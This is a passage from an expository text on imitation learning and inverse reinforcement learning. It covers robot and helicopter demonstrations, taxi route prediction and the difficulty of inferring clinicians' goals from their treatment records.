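Another approach is to record what the expert was paying attention to, which the 1992 flight log left out. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each image, software marked the places the person looked at around that moment. Training then penalized the copy when the active parts of its image-processing network did not match those places. After training, the copy could run without an eye tracker.

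In Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the method scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning. In one game, Demon Attack, the printed action cut the cloned player's score from 734 to 263, and training with gaze brought it back up to 437. On the unaltered games the average gain was 13.0%. In driving it was about 8%, on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. (The abstract's much larger figures, 179% and 76%, compare the method's gain over cloning with the gains of rival methods.)

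Recording gaze takes no extra effort from experts and doesn't require them to explain anything, which makes it attractive for capturing tacit knowledge. But people sometimes look at things that don't affect their decisions, and use things they hear or feel. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time and isn't in any one part of the image.

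In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the expert more directly which objects matter. The expert puts small markers on those objects before a demonstration, then names them aloud while guiding the robot. Software blacks out the rest of each image, and the robot learns the task from what remains. Another network then learns to extract the same information from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

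Ten people spent five minutes with this method and five with plain cloning, teaching a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about nine demonstrations with the markers and speech and eleven without. The researchers then trained a copy of each kind on seven minutes' worth of demonstrations. The copy trained with markers and speech had 13 demonstrations and succeeded in more than 77% of the tests, while the plain copy had 15 and succeeded in about 40%. The test used only nine arrangements of the objects, repeated over three training runs, and eight of the ten people had some experience with robots.

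This method works if the teacher knows what matters. Pointing to a cup is easy, but experts often leave things out, as the colonoscopy teachers did. Dai and colleagues recognize that a teacher might forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. Forgetting an essential object could do more harm than an incomplete explanation usually does, because the software would hide that object from the robot.

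A third possibility is to record only the expert's corrections. Guo and colleagues start with a general-purpose robot model and leave it unchanged. A person takes over when it goes wrong, and a small additional network learns what to add to the model's action. It might seem sensible to show this network the action it is supposed to correct, but doing so brings causal confusion back. The required correction is

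correction = person's action − model's action

If the small network receives the model's action as input, it can copy that action with the sign reversed, which cancels the model out. It then has to learn the person's entire action from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that the best solution to this problem is the same as the best solution to ordinary cloning, however much data there is. They therefore give the small network the size of the model's action but not its direction.

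In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the unaided model succeeded 57.5% of the time. The added network raised this to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the network received the model's full action as input. On a real robot, two hours of corrections raised the success rate for inserting plugs into sockets from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the whole model with the same amount of human correction added to its training data raised the rate to only 20.0%. Each real-robot rate comes from 30 attempts.

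Many current robot models also take instructions in ordinary language, but Guo and colleagues cite several recent studies which found that some general-purpose robot policies ignore the instruction and link their actions to the camera's viewpoint. Changing the wording often makes little difference to what the robot does. One of the studies attributes this to an imbalance in the input, which contains only a few words but a constant stream of images. If nearly every demonstration in a particular kitchen shows someone picking up the cup, the sight of that kitchen predicts the action almost as well as the words do, and a robot trained there may reach for the cup when someone asks for the bowl.

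## Helicopter aerobatics: inferring the maneuver the pilot intended

A robot that reaches for the cup when it sees a certain kitchen has learned an action without its purpose. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng of Stanford University, later joined by Adam Coates, tried to infer the purpose of actions from demonstrations, including the trade-offs between aims that GRAIL had left out. They began with simulated driving, then moved to a model helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert pilot. None of his flights was perfect, so the team had to infer what he had intended to do.

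### Matching what a driver achieves

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. A highway driver wants to keep a safe distance, hold a reasonable speed and not change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not think they could say exactly how much each should count.

Their method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of the situation that engineers choose in advance:

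reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

A policy's *feature expectations* are the average amounts of each feature it collects over a trip, with later moments counting slightly less. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's average total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. The method finds a policy in four steps:

1. Measure the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and start with any policy at all.
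2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. (The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would always widen the margin.)
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and measure its feature expectations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin.

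Suppose there are only two features, the share of time in the right lane and the share of time at a safe distance from other cars. For simplicity, every moment counts equally.

| Policy | Right lane | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Starting policy: left lane, close behind the next car | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A: never leaves the right lane | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Policy B: changes lanes whenever a gap closes | 0.2 | 1.0 |

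In the first round, weights of 0.6 for the right lane and 0.8 for distance give the widest margin. The driver scores 1.0 (0.6² + 0.8²) and the starting policy scores 0. If policy A is the best one for these weights, with a score of 1.08, the loop adds it to the list. In the second round, the driver has to beat both the starting policy and A. The best weights for this are about −0.51 for the right lane and 0.86 for distance, which give the driver 0.38 and the other two 0. Policy B does best on these weights, at about 0.75. The loop then stops because the driver's figures lie exactly halfway between A's and B's, so no weights can put her ahead of both.

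Before each trip, the finished copy picks A or B with equal probability and drives that way for the whole trip. On average it spends 0.6 of its time in the right lane and 0.8 at a safe distance, as she does. If her true weights are 0.3 and 0.7, she scores 0.74 per trip. The copy scores 0.72 on half its trips and 0.76 on the other half, so it also averages 0.74. The averages would match for any other weights too.

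An approximate match is nearly as good. If w stands for the driver's true weights and μ for a policy's feature expectations, then

difference in reward = |w·μ(copy) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ (length of w) × (distance between the two μ's)

Because w has length at most 1, a copy whose feature expectations are within 0.01 of the driver's earns a reward within 0.01 of hers, even though nobody knows what her reward is. The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of possible situations.

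The method does not need the true weights and may never find them. The −0.51 weight for the right lane served only to find policy B and does not reflect the driver's own view of that lane. The copy also never drives like her on any single trip, and on half its trips it is too close to other cars 40% of the time. As an alternative, Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person look through the policies and choose an acceptable one.

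They tested the method on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares where a few regions carried rewards. It performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations. A plain copy, which repeated the expert's action in squares where the demonstrations included one and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. But the comparison favored the inverse method, because it used an exact model of how moves worked on the grid and the plain copy did not.

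In a highway simulator, one of the two researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. These are the results for three styles:

| Style | Time in collision, person | Time in collision, copy | Weight on collisions | Highest lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 0.032 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | 0.059 |
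| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | 0.813 |

The person collided equally often in the second and third styles, on purpose in the second and through indifference in the third, so counting collisions could not have distinguished them. In the weights, collisions count for more than any lane in the second style and for almost nothing in the third, where a preference for the middle lane explains the driving. However, Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection, and their theory does not guarantee that any particular set of weights is meaningful.

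### Taxi drivers who don't always take the best route

People do not choose the best option every time, and usually no single optimal policy then matches their averages. Feature matching has to fall back on mixtures like the coin toss, and many different mixtures fit equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by assigning odds to whole routes. Of all the odds that match the drivers' average features, they take the most evenly spread (those with maximum *entropy*), so that the model has no preferences beyond the ones the features require. The result is a formula:

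probability of a route = exp(w·f) / Z

Here f lists the route's total for each feature, w·f is the route's score, and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all the routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal scores are equally likely, and each extra point makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. If three routes score −10, −11 and −13, their probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%, so a driver who takes the second-best route a quarter of the time is consistent with the model.

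Doubling every weight would double the gaps and raise the best route's share to 88%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently a driver chooses, while their proportions reflect what the driver prefers. This allows for random mistakes, but a systematic error still looks like a preference.

Training adjusts the weights until the model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. If the model's routes average three left turns and the drivers' average two, training lowers the weight on left turns.

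Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described routes by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained a model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
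|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Weights that put real routes ahead of all others | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Odds assigned at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The third model assigns odds junction by junction, so a route's odds depend on where it branches from the others. The maximum-entropy model avoids this flaw. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport, and two of them begin along the same street. The third model assigns half the trips to that street, so its two routes get 25% each and the other route gets 50%. On the way back, the routes branch differently, so the odds change even though the routes are equally good.

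Assuming that every driver takes the fastest route predicted 72.4% of the distance, and the learned preferences added 6.4 percentage points. Those preferences were collective, with one set of weights for all 25 drivers. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that watching a single user would be enough to personalize the recommendations. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, describes the method as modeling the "underlying reasons that people take different actions." The method uses 22 features of roads, so it can find only reasons that concern those features. If one driver avoids a street because a passenger once robbed him there, the model will attribute this to the number of lanes or treat it as chance.

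### Weights that were unsafe to fly

The Stanford helicopter was a radio-controlled model about 1.35 meters long. For *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a reward function with 24 features, including errors in position, speed and orientation and the size of changes to the controls. They recorded a pilot and used the 2004 method to find the weight of each feature.

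The method has to try poor policies before it reaches a good one. This is harmless in a driving simulator, but on the helicopter the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. The engineers therefore compared the computer's flying with the pilot's and adjusted the weights by hand. For example, the first controller for flips made the helicopter oscillate, which didn't happen when the pilot flew them, so the engineers raised the penalty for rapid control changes. The weights therefore depended on both the pilot's example and the engineers' judgment of which differences mattered.

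With these weights, the helicopter could fly flips, rolls and *funnels*, which are fast sideways circles with the nose or tail pointing at the center. It held a tail-in funnel to within about 1.5 meters for twelve circuits. The team reports that expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for at most one or two circuits.

The controllers also needed a target path, which the engineers wrote by hand. This was hard because the path had to be one the helicopter could physically fly. In a *tic-toc*, the helicopter hangs with its tail toward the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The team tried repeatedly to write a path for this maneuver, but every attempt failed.

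### One hidden path behind several flawed flights

An expert pilot, Garett Oku, could fly a tic-toc, though never perfectly and never twice in the same way. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treat each of his flights as a distorted view of a single path that he intended and never quite flew:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + noise

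The "state" includes position, speed, orientation, rotation and the pilot's control settings. Each part of the equation accounts for a different kind of imperfection.

The model matches each moment of a flight to a moment on the intended path to allow for differences in pace. If one flight reaches the top of a loop after four seconds and another after five, averaging them second by second produces a loop with a lower top than either. The intended path therefore has about twice as many time steps as a flight, and each recorded step can advance one, two or three steps along it, where two is the normal pace and three means the pilot was flying faster than normal.

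The drift term allows for the helicopter's gradual wandering during a maneuver, which even an expert finds hard to prevent. Noise covers the pilot's other errors and sensor inaccuracy. The intended path must also roughly obey a model of the helicopter's physics, so the program cannot produce a path that is impossible to fly.

If the program knew the intended path, it could easily work out the pace of each flight, and if it knew the pace, it could easily estimate the path. It knows neither, so it alternates:

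1. Stretch all the flights evenly to the length of the intended path.
2. Holding this alignment fixed, estimate the path with a *Kalman smoother*. At every moment, this weighs the recorded flights against what the physics model predicts from the moments before and after. Then re-estimate how much noise there is in each.
3. Holding the path fixed, realign each flight. A technique from speech recognition, *dynamic time warping*, finds the best pace for each flight separately.
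4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Aligning the flights also improved the physics model. In violent maneuvers, the basic model's estimate of vertical acceleration could be off by up to 3 g, partly because the model left out the air that the rotor stirs up. The same errors appeared at the same points in each aligned flight, so the program could add a correction at each point.

As with averaging several people's judgments, combining the flights cancels random errors but not habitual ones. If the pilot drifts 2 meters east on every flip, the program cannot distinguish the drift from an intended movement.

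The team dealt with this by telling the program that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and that a "hurricane," a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal one. The program treated each rule as an extra, slightly uncertain observation of the intended path. Coates and colleagues compare these rules to the advice a novice pilot gets. A pilot can put such advice into words, but nobody on the team could write down a workable path for a tic-toc, so the program needed the recordings as well. Shiraz's trainers similarly had to combine rules with demonstrations.

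### How well it flew

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full procedure. The pilot flew for 20 minutes to provide data for the basic physics model, then demonstrated a maneuver about ten times. The team picked the five or so better attempts and ran the program on them to infer the intended path. Engineers then chose a reward that penalized departures from that path, and a controller planned the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. Teaching a new maneuver took less than an hour.

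The helicopter flew the tic-toc successfully on the first attempt. It also flew continuous flips and rolls and two complete airshows, the first of which included loops, stall-turns, a hurricane, tic-tocs and an upside-down hover. During rolls its position varied by about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters for the team's earlier controller with a handwritten path. In its first airshow it strayed from the target path by an average (root mean square) of 3.29 meters. This fell to 1.75 meters after the team improved the physics model with data from the helicopter's own flights.

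Plots of the flights show the helicopter following the target path more consistently than the pilot usually did, and he agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This is stronger evidence for the clean-up effect than the smooth flying of the 1992 autopilots, because the pilot judged the result. But the target path was the team's estimate of what he intended, and an expert who deliberately varied his loops would also look inconsistent compared with it.

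For emergency landings without engine power, the team went beyond the pilot's demonstrations. They took his best final slowdown and stretched it so that the helicopter ended with no forward speed, which made the target partly an engineer's idea of a good landing. All 25 test landings were gentle.

The program recovered a path for each maneuver, and the pilot's example helped the engineers set trade-offs among features they had chosen. The program did not recover why he flew a loop at that point in the show or what would make him abandon one. It also lacked some of his skill. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* says Oku can pick up a helicopter he has never seen and perform aerobatics with it. The program needed flight data from the machine it would fly, although it could adjust to modest changes in that machine.

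### Goals under new conditions

A target path is still more useful than a list of control movements when conditions change. In a wind of about 20 miles per hour, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off its path during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees inward to get back. The controller could work out this recovery because it had two things the 1992 autopilots lacked, a target path to return to and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls.

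The team also made the helicopter perform *chaos*, a maneuver that pilots consider among the hardest, without any demonstration of it. In chaos, the helicopter flips in place while spinning about its vertical axis. They redesigned the controller to ignore which way the nose pointed, gave it the path for flips, and set the spin to 320 degrees a second. A clone of the pilot's stick movements would have been useless, since the spin constantly changes what each movement does.

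Recent papers make the same case more generally. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) recommends plain cloning when the copy will operate under the same conditions as the recordings, because it takes fewer resources and is often sufficient. But cloning offers no principled way to predict what the expert would do if the environment changed or a firm introduced bonuses.

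An inferred reward can be used to predict what an expert would do in new conditions, but the prediction is only as good as the reward and the model of those conditions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers drivers recorded on a test track and a copy that must drive on city streets. The copy can go wrong because the inferred reward doesn't match what the drivers wanted, or because the model of how the city behaves is wrong. A behavioral clone avoids the second kind of error only because it has no model of the city.

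In experiments by Villin and colleagues, inferring rewards under carefully chosen conditions worked better in unfamiliar ones than the imitation methods and rival inverse methods they tested. *ConTraIRL* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which both the environment and the goal change. Its program gets complete demonstrations for some combinations of environment and goal. To handle other combinations, it uses those demonstrations plus a few of the expert's states from the new combination, each labeled with the stage of the task.

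Recordings from a single environment still leave the reward ambiguous. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that rewards which explain the same expert equally well can call for different behavior in other environments. A pilot who flips a helicopter in place on a calm day might be trying to stay above one spot on the ground or to stay still relative to the air, and his flights would look the same either way. In a 20-mile-an-hour wind, he would have to fight the wind to meet the first goal but drift with it to meet the second. The Stanford helicopter fought the wind because its engineers had specified that a good flip stays above the same spot.

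## Doctors' treatment decisions: why behavior does not settle the goal

A doctor's aims are harder to specify than the goal of a helicopter flip. Suppose an emergency doctor orders a head scan for 60 of every 100 patients with a bad headache, while his colleagues scan 35. He may want to be sure of the diagnosis, he may fear a lawsuit from a patient whose bleed he missed, or he may have trained at a hospital that scanned everybody and never reconsidered the habit. His current hospital's records of symptoms, orders and results can fit all three explanations equally well.

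The hospital needs to know which explanation is right if the law or the equipment is about to change, or if it wants a program that achieves the doctor's aims better than he does.

### Different goals, same best choice

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards could explain the behavior of someone who always acts optimally. Let V(s′) be the total reward the doctor can expect from situation s′ onward. A reward fits his behavior if, in every situation,

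average V(s′) after his action ≥ average V(s′) after any other action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows that the reward for the doctor's current situation cancels out of the test of whether his choice is optimal, because that reward is the same whatever he does next. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because both sides of the comparison are then zero. Any treatment would therefore count as optimal for a doctor who cares about nothing.

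To choose among the rewards that fit the observed behavior, Ng and Russell added a penalty that favors rewards with nonzero values in only a few situations, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. This favors a simple reward, but a doctor's real goals may be more complicated.

Even a sensible reward has many equivalents. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the formula for *reward shaping*, which they credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues:

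new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can assign any number to each situation, and γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the doctor values a correct diagnosis at 10 and a scan at −1. He is always right with a scan and right 70% of the time without one. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Let Φ be 10 while a patient in the department has a scan on file, and 0 otherwise.

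| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Order a scan | −1 | 9 |
| Discharge the patient after the scan | 10 | 0 |
| Total with a scan | 9 | 9 |
| Total without a scan (average) | 7 | 7 |

Under the original reward, the doctor puts up with the scan for the sake of the diagnosis. Under the shaped one, he enjoys ordering the scan and gains nothing by then diagnosing the patient correctly, much like a doctor who only wants proof that he ordered it. Under both rewards, scanning beats not scanning by 9 to 7. Φ adds an amount when the scan goes on file and subtracts the same amount when the patient leaves, so the best policy never changes. Shaping therefore doesn't affect predictions of the doctor's choices, but it can badly mislead someone who reads the reward as his motive.

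### Goals and planners

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward, produces exactly the observed policy. These pairs all fit the doctor:

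| Planner | Goal | The doctor this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | Correct diagnoses | Careful |
| Chooses well | No lawsuits | Defensive |
| Overestimates what scans reveal | Correct diagnoses at low cost | Mistaken |
| Gives the same orders whatever the goal | None | Acts purely from habit |
| Picks whatever scores highest right now | One point for each order he actually gives | Wants to do exactly what he does |
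| Picks whatever scores lowest right now | Minus one point for each order he actually gives | Dislikes everything he does and always does it |
| Chooses as badly as possible | Wrong diagnoses | Tries to misdiagnose and always fails |

The last four rows apply Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to the doctor. The same method works for any goal, because we can always define a planner that turns that goal into his actual orders.

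Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this doesn't help:

1. Running a pair's planner on its goal produces the doctor's orders. A program for any fitting pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the orders themselves.
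2. The habit pair and the two pairs that award points for his actual orders need only a few extra lines on top of that program. They are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Turning the careful doctor into the one who fails to misdiagnose takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the goal. Those two pairs are about equally simple.
4. A realistic pair has to state how strong each of his biases is and when it applies. It is probably longer than the absurd ones.

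Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the second and third steps assume a programming language in which the constructions are short, and that the fourth is an informal argument. They also show that whatever a program does in pursuit of an inferred goal, it would fall short on some goal that fits the behavior by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behavior alone. One such assumption, that doctors don't want wrong diagnoses, rules out the last row of the table, but the hospital probably never took that row seriously. The hospital still has to decide whether the doctor is careful, defensive or mistaken, and people's assumptions differ on that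 question.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Most inverse methods assume that people act optimally apart from some random noise. Skalse and Abate asked how much the results suffer when this model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

The method cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if it uses a discount rate that differs at all from the person's own. The same is true if it uses slightly wrong probabilities for each action's outcomes, such as how often a scan produces a false alarm.

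Shaping explains how such a small mistake can matter so much. Suppose the doctor's discount rate is 0.95 per step and the program assumes 0.96. Shaping terms that cancel at 0.96 do not quite cancel at 0.95, and each later situation leaves behind

(0.96 − 0.95) × Φ(situation)

before discounting. If Φ is 10 for a scan on file, the leftover is 0.1, which hardly matters. If Φ is 1,000, the leftover is 10, as much as a correct diagnosis is worth. The doctor's orders put no limit on Φ.

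Small errors in the observed behavior can also lead a method to infer the wrong preferences. For example, it may infer opposite preferences for a doctor who scans 51% of borderline patients and one who scans 49%. However, misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a method may consider could avoid some of them, as long as the true reward is still one of the candidates. The taxi study's 22 road features set such a limit.

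### Reading clinicians' priorities from records

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) reverses the usual procedure. An investigator specifies what clinicians ought to want, and the method infers how they depart from the best way of getting it. It estimates how consistently they choose the better action, how far they overrate or underrate the evidence, and how readily they change their beliefs.

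A simulation shows why this might be better than inferring the goal. Half the patients have a disease, and a test is right 70% of the time. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive tests, when the chance of disease is about 93%. Two biased doctors stop after two, when it is about 84%. One overestimates how much the tests reveal, while the other reads them correctly but needs less evidence to decide.

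Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributed both doctors' behavior to caring too little about mistakes. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.70 times as much as a correct one to the first doctor and 2.60 times as much to the second, with margins of about 0.3, but the true figure for both was 3.60. It had represented two different biases as the same false preference. Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished the two biases.

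Jarrett and colleagues then applied their method to 1,737 patients in a long-running American study of Alzheimer's disease, where clinicians decided every six months whether to order an MRI scan. They assumed a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the clinicians' optimism was about 0.26 for patients overall, but below 0.002 for women, patients over 75 and patients with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. They note that this agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

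However, the result depends on the goal that Jarrett and colleagues assumed. If some clinicians ordered scans to protect themselves, the method would have attributed the extra scans to bias. Jarrett and colleagues say that their estimates describe clinicians *as if* they reasoned this way, and don't claim to show how clinicians actually think. The estimates also pool many clinicians, so they can't separate one doctor's habits from common practice.

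Priorities can change over the years too. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. Whenever a liver became available, someone chose a patient from the waiting list. Their model scores each patient by a weighted sum of eight features, such as age, blood-type mismatch and laboratory results, and gives higher-scoring patients a better chance of selection. The model allows the weights to change from one decision to the next but makes large jumps unlikely.

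In 2000, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and INR (a measure of blood clotting) mattered least of the eight. Both gained importance during the following decade, lost some toward its end and rose again after 2015. The model was given no information about transplant policy, but these changes match the policy's history. In 2002 the authorities introduced MELD, a score of how sick a patient is that weights creatinine and INR heavily. Doctors later made more use of exceptions for conditions the score doesn't account for, such as liver cancer, and in 2015 the authorities capped these exceptions. Bilirubin, another part of the score, became more important only from 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for this.

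They also tested the method on simulated decision-makers with known weights, using data on real patients and livers. When a decision-maker's weights changed suddenly, the method's average error in the weights was 0.150, against 0.262 for a standard inverse method that assumes fixed weights. When the weights changed gradually, the errors were 0.134 and 0.165. Dividing the record into five periods and fitting each separately did worse than either method, because each period had less data.

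This is good evidence that a program can recover what decisions depended on and when that changed. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a surgeon who came to believe that creatinine mattered and one who merely followed the new score would have chosen the same patients. Hüyük and colleagues state that their method does not identify anyone's real intentions.

Some decisions are more informative than others. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which covers patients at risk of septic shock, points out that most treatment decisions come at stable moments, when any reasonable choice leads to a similar result. Its method therefore gives more weight to the few decisions that affect whether the patient gets worse, and to those where expert and non-expert clinicians choose differently. In the headache doctor's record, the 35 or so patients whom every doctor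 would scan reveal little about him, so the other 25 matter more.

### What the doctor saw and the record lacks

Some of those 25 patients may have had symptoms that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple example in which doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, the doctors seem to choose A at random for one patient in four.

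The doctors were perfectly consistent and had no general preference for B. But applying the formula from the taxi study to this three-to-one split would give a mild preference for B, worth about 1.1 points for every patient (the logarithm of 3), plus a good deal of inconsistency. A clone that picks treatments at random in the same proportions gives the right one to only 62.5% of patients (0.25² + 0.75²). A clone that always picks the more common treatment is right for 75%, but it gives the wrong one to everyone with low blood pressure, because the clean-up effect has removed judgment that looked like random slips.

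An *unobserved confounder* is something missing from the data that influences both an action and its result. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from highway driving. Drones record the cars' positions and speeds from above, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always chooses correctly and scores 1, but a clone that perfectly matches the driver's recorded odds of choosing each action scores 0.5.

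Zhang and colleagues also worked out when a copy can still do as well as the expert. Someone first draws a causal diagram, with arrows showing what influences what. If the copy sees everything that influenced the expert's choice, plain cloning works. If it doesn't, copying still works when some of the recorded information accounts for every link between the action and the result, apart from the action's own effects. Three versions of the headache doctor illustrate the rule:

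- He scans more when the scanner is free, and this has no other effect on patients. The copy can do as well as he does without knowing about the scanner, by ordering scans at the same overall rate.
- He relies on a nurse's written urgency code, which reflects how ill the patient looks. The copy never sees the patient, but it can use the code.
- He hears a patient describe the headache as sudden and violent, and nobody writes this down. It affects both his decision and the patient's prospects, so the diagram offers no guarantee that any copy can match him.

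Copying is sometimes possible even in the third case, depending on the numbers in the particular record. But the whole analysis depends on a correct diagram, and the hospital can't draw one from its records alone, because it would have to know that the doctor listens for something he doesn't record.

More recent methods extend this theory. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates information that only the expert saw from noise that neither the expert nor the copy could see. Its method uses each case's earlier history to keep the noise from distorting the copy, and the paper reports better results than existing causal methods on tasks that include simulated robots. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines the causal theory with inverse reinforcement learning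 for longer tasks. In its tests, every method that ignored hidden causes failed to learn anything meaningful, while the new method sometimes outperformed the expert.

### When the learned goal is a spurious cue

An inferred reward can also contain the kind of causal confusion that made a copied driver rely on its own brake light. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from data showing which of two attempts at a task was better. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they defined a true reward and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

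| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon close to the person's mouth. Nearly all the attempts approached from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the head almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward gave points for moving in that direction, and the robot kept going past the mouth. The reward was at fault because it scored this behavior higher than feeding the person properly.

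Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs, noisy comparisons and missing information could all make the problem worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion*.

Maximizing a flawed learned reward could be worse for a hospital than using a flawed clone. If reviewers compare pairs of cases and prefer the ones where the doctor was thorough, and thorough doctors also order more scans, the learned reward may give points for the scans themselves. A clone of the headache doctor would still scan about 60 patients in 100, but a program that maximizes this reward might scan all 100.

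### Changing the conditions, modeling the biases, asking

One reply to these problems is to watch the person under different conditions, as in the adjuster's case when reopened files go to another team. Two changes would help to separate the explanations for the doctor's scans:

| Explanation | The law bars lawsuits over missed bleeds | A quick blood test can rule out a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants accuracy | Scans as before | Scans less |
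| Fears lawsuits | Scans less | Scans less only if the test would protect him in court |
| Habit | Scans as before | Scans as before |

A hospital could learn a lot from such changes, but Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies, even if the record covers every environment the doctor could face. If he goes on scanning after the law changes, he may want accuracy, or he may fear lawsuits and not have heard about the new law. To tell which, the hospital has to assume something about what he knows and how quickly he adapts.

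Researchers can also build known biases into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that account for people avoiding risk, or discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Partial improvements can therefore help, although the worst-case results alone might suggest they are useless. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead, and had serious practical difficulties.

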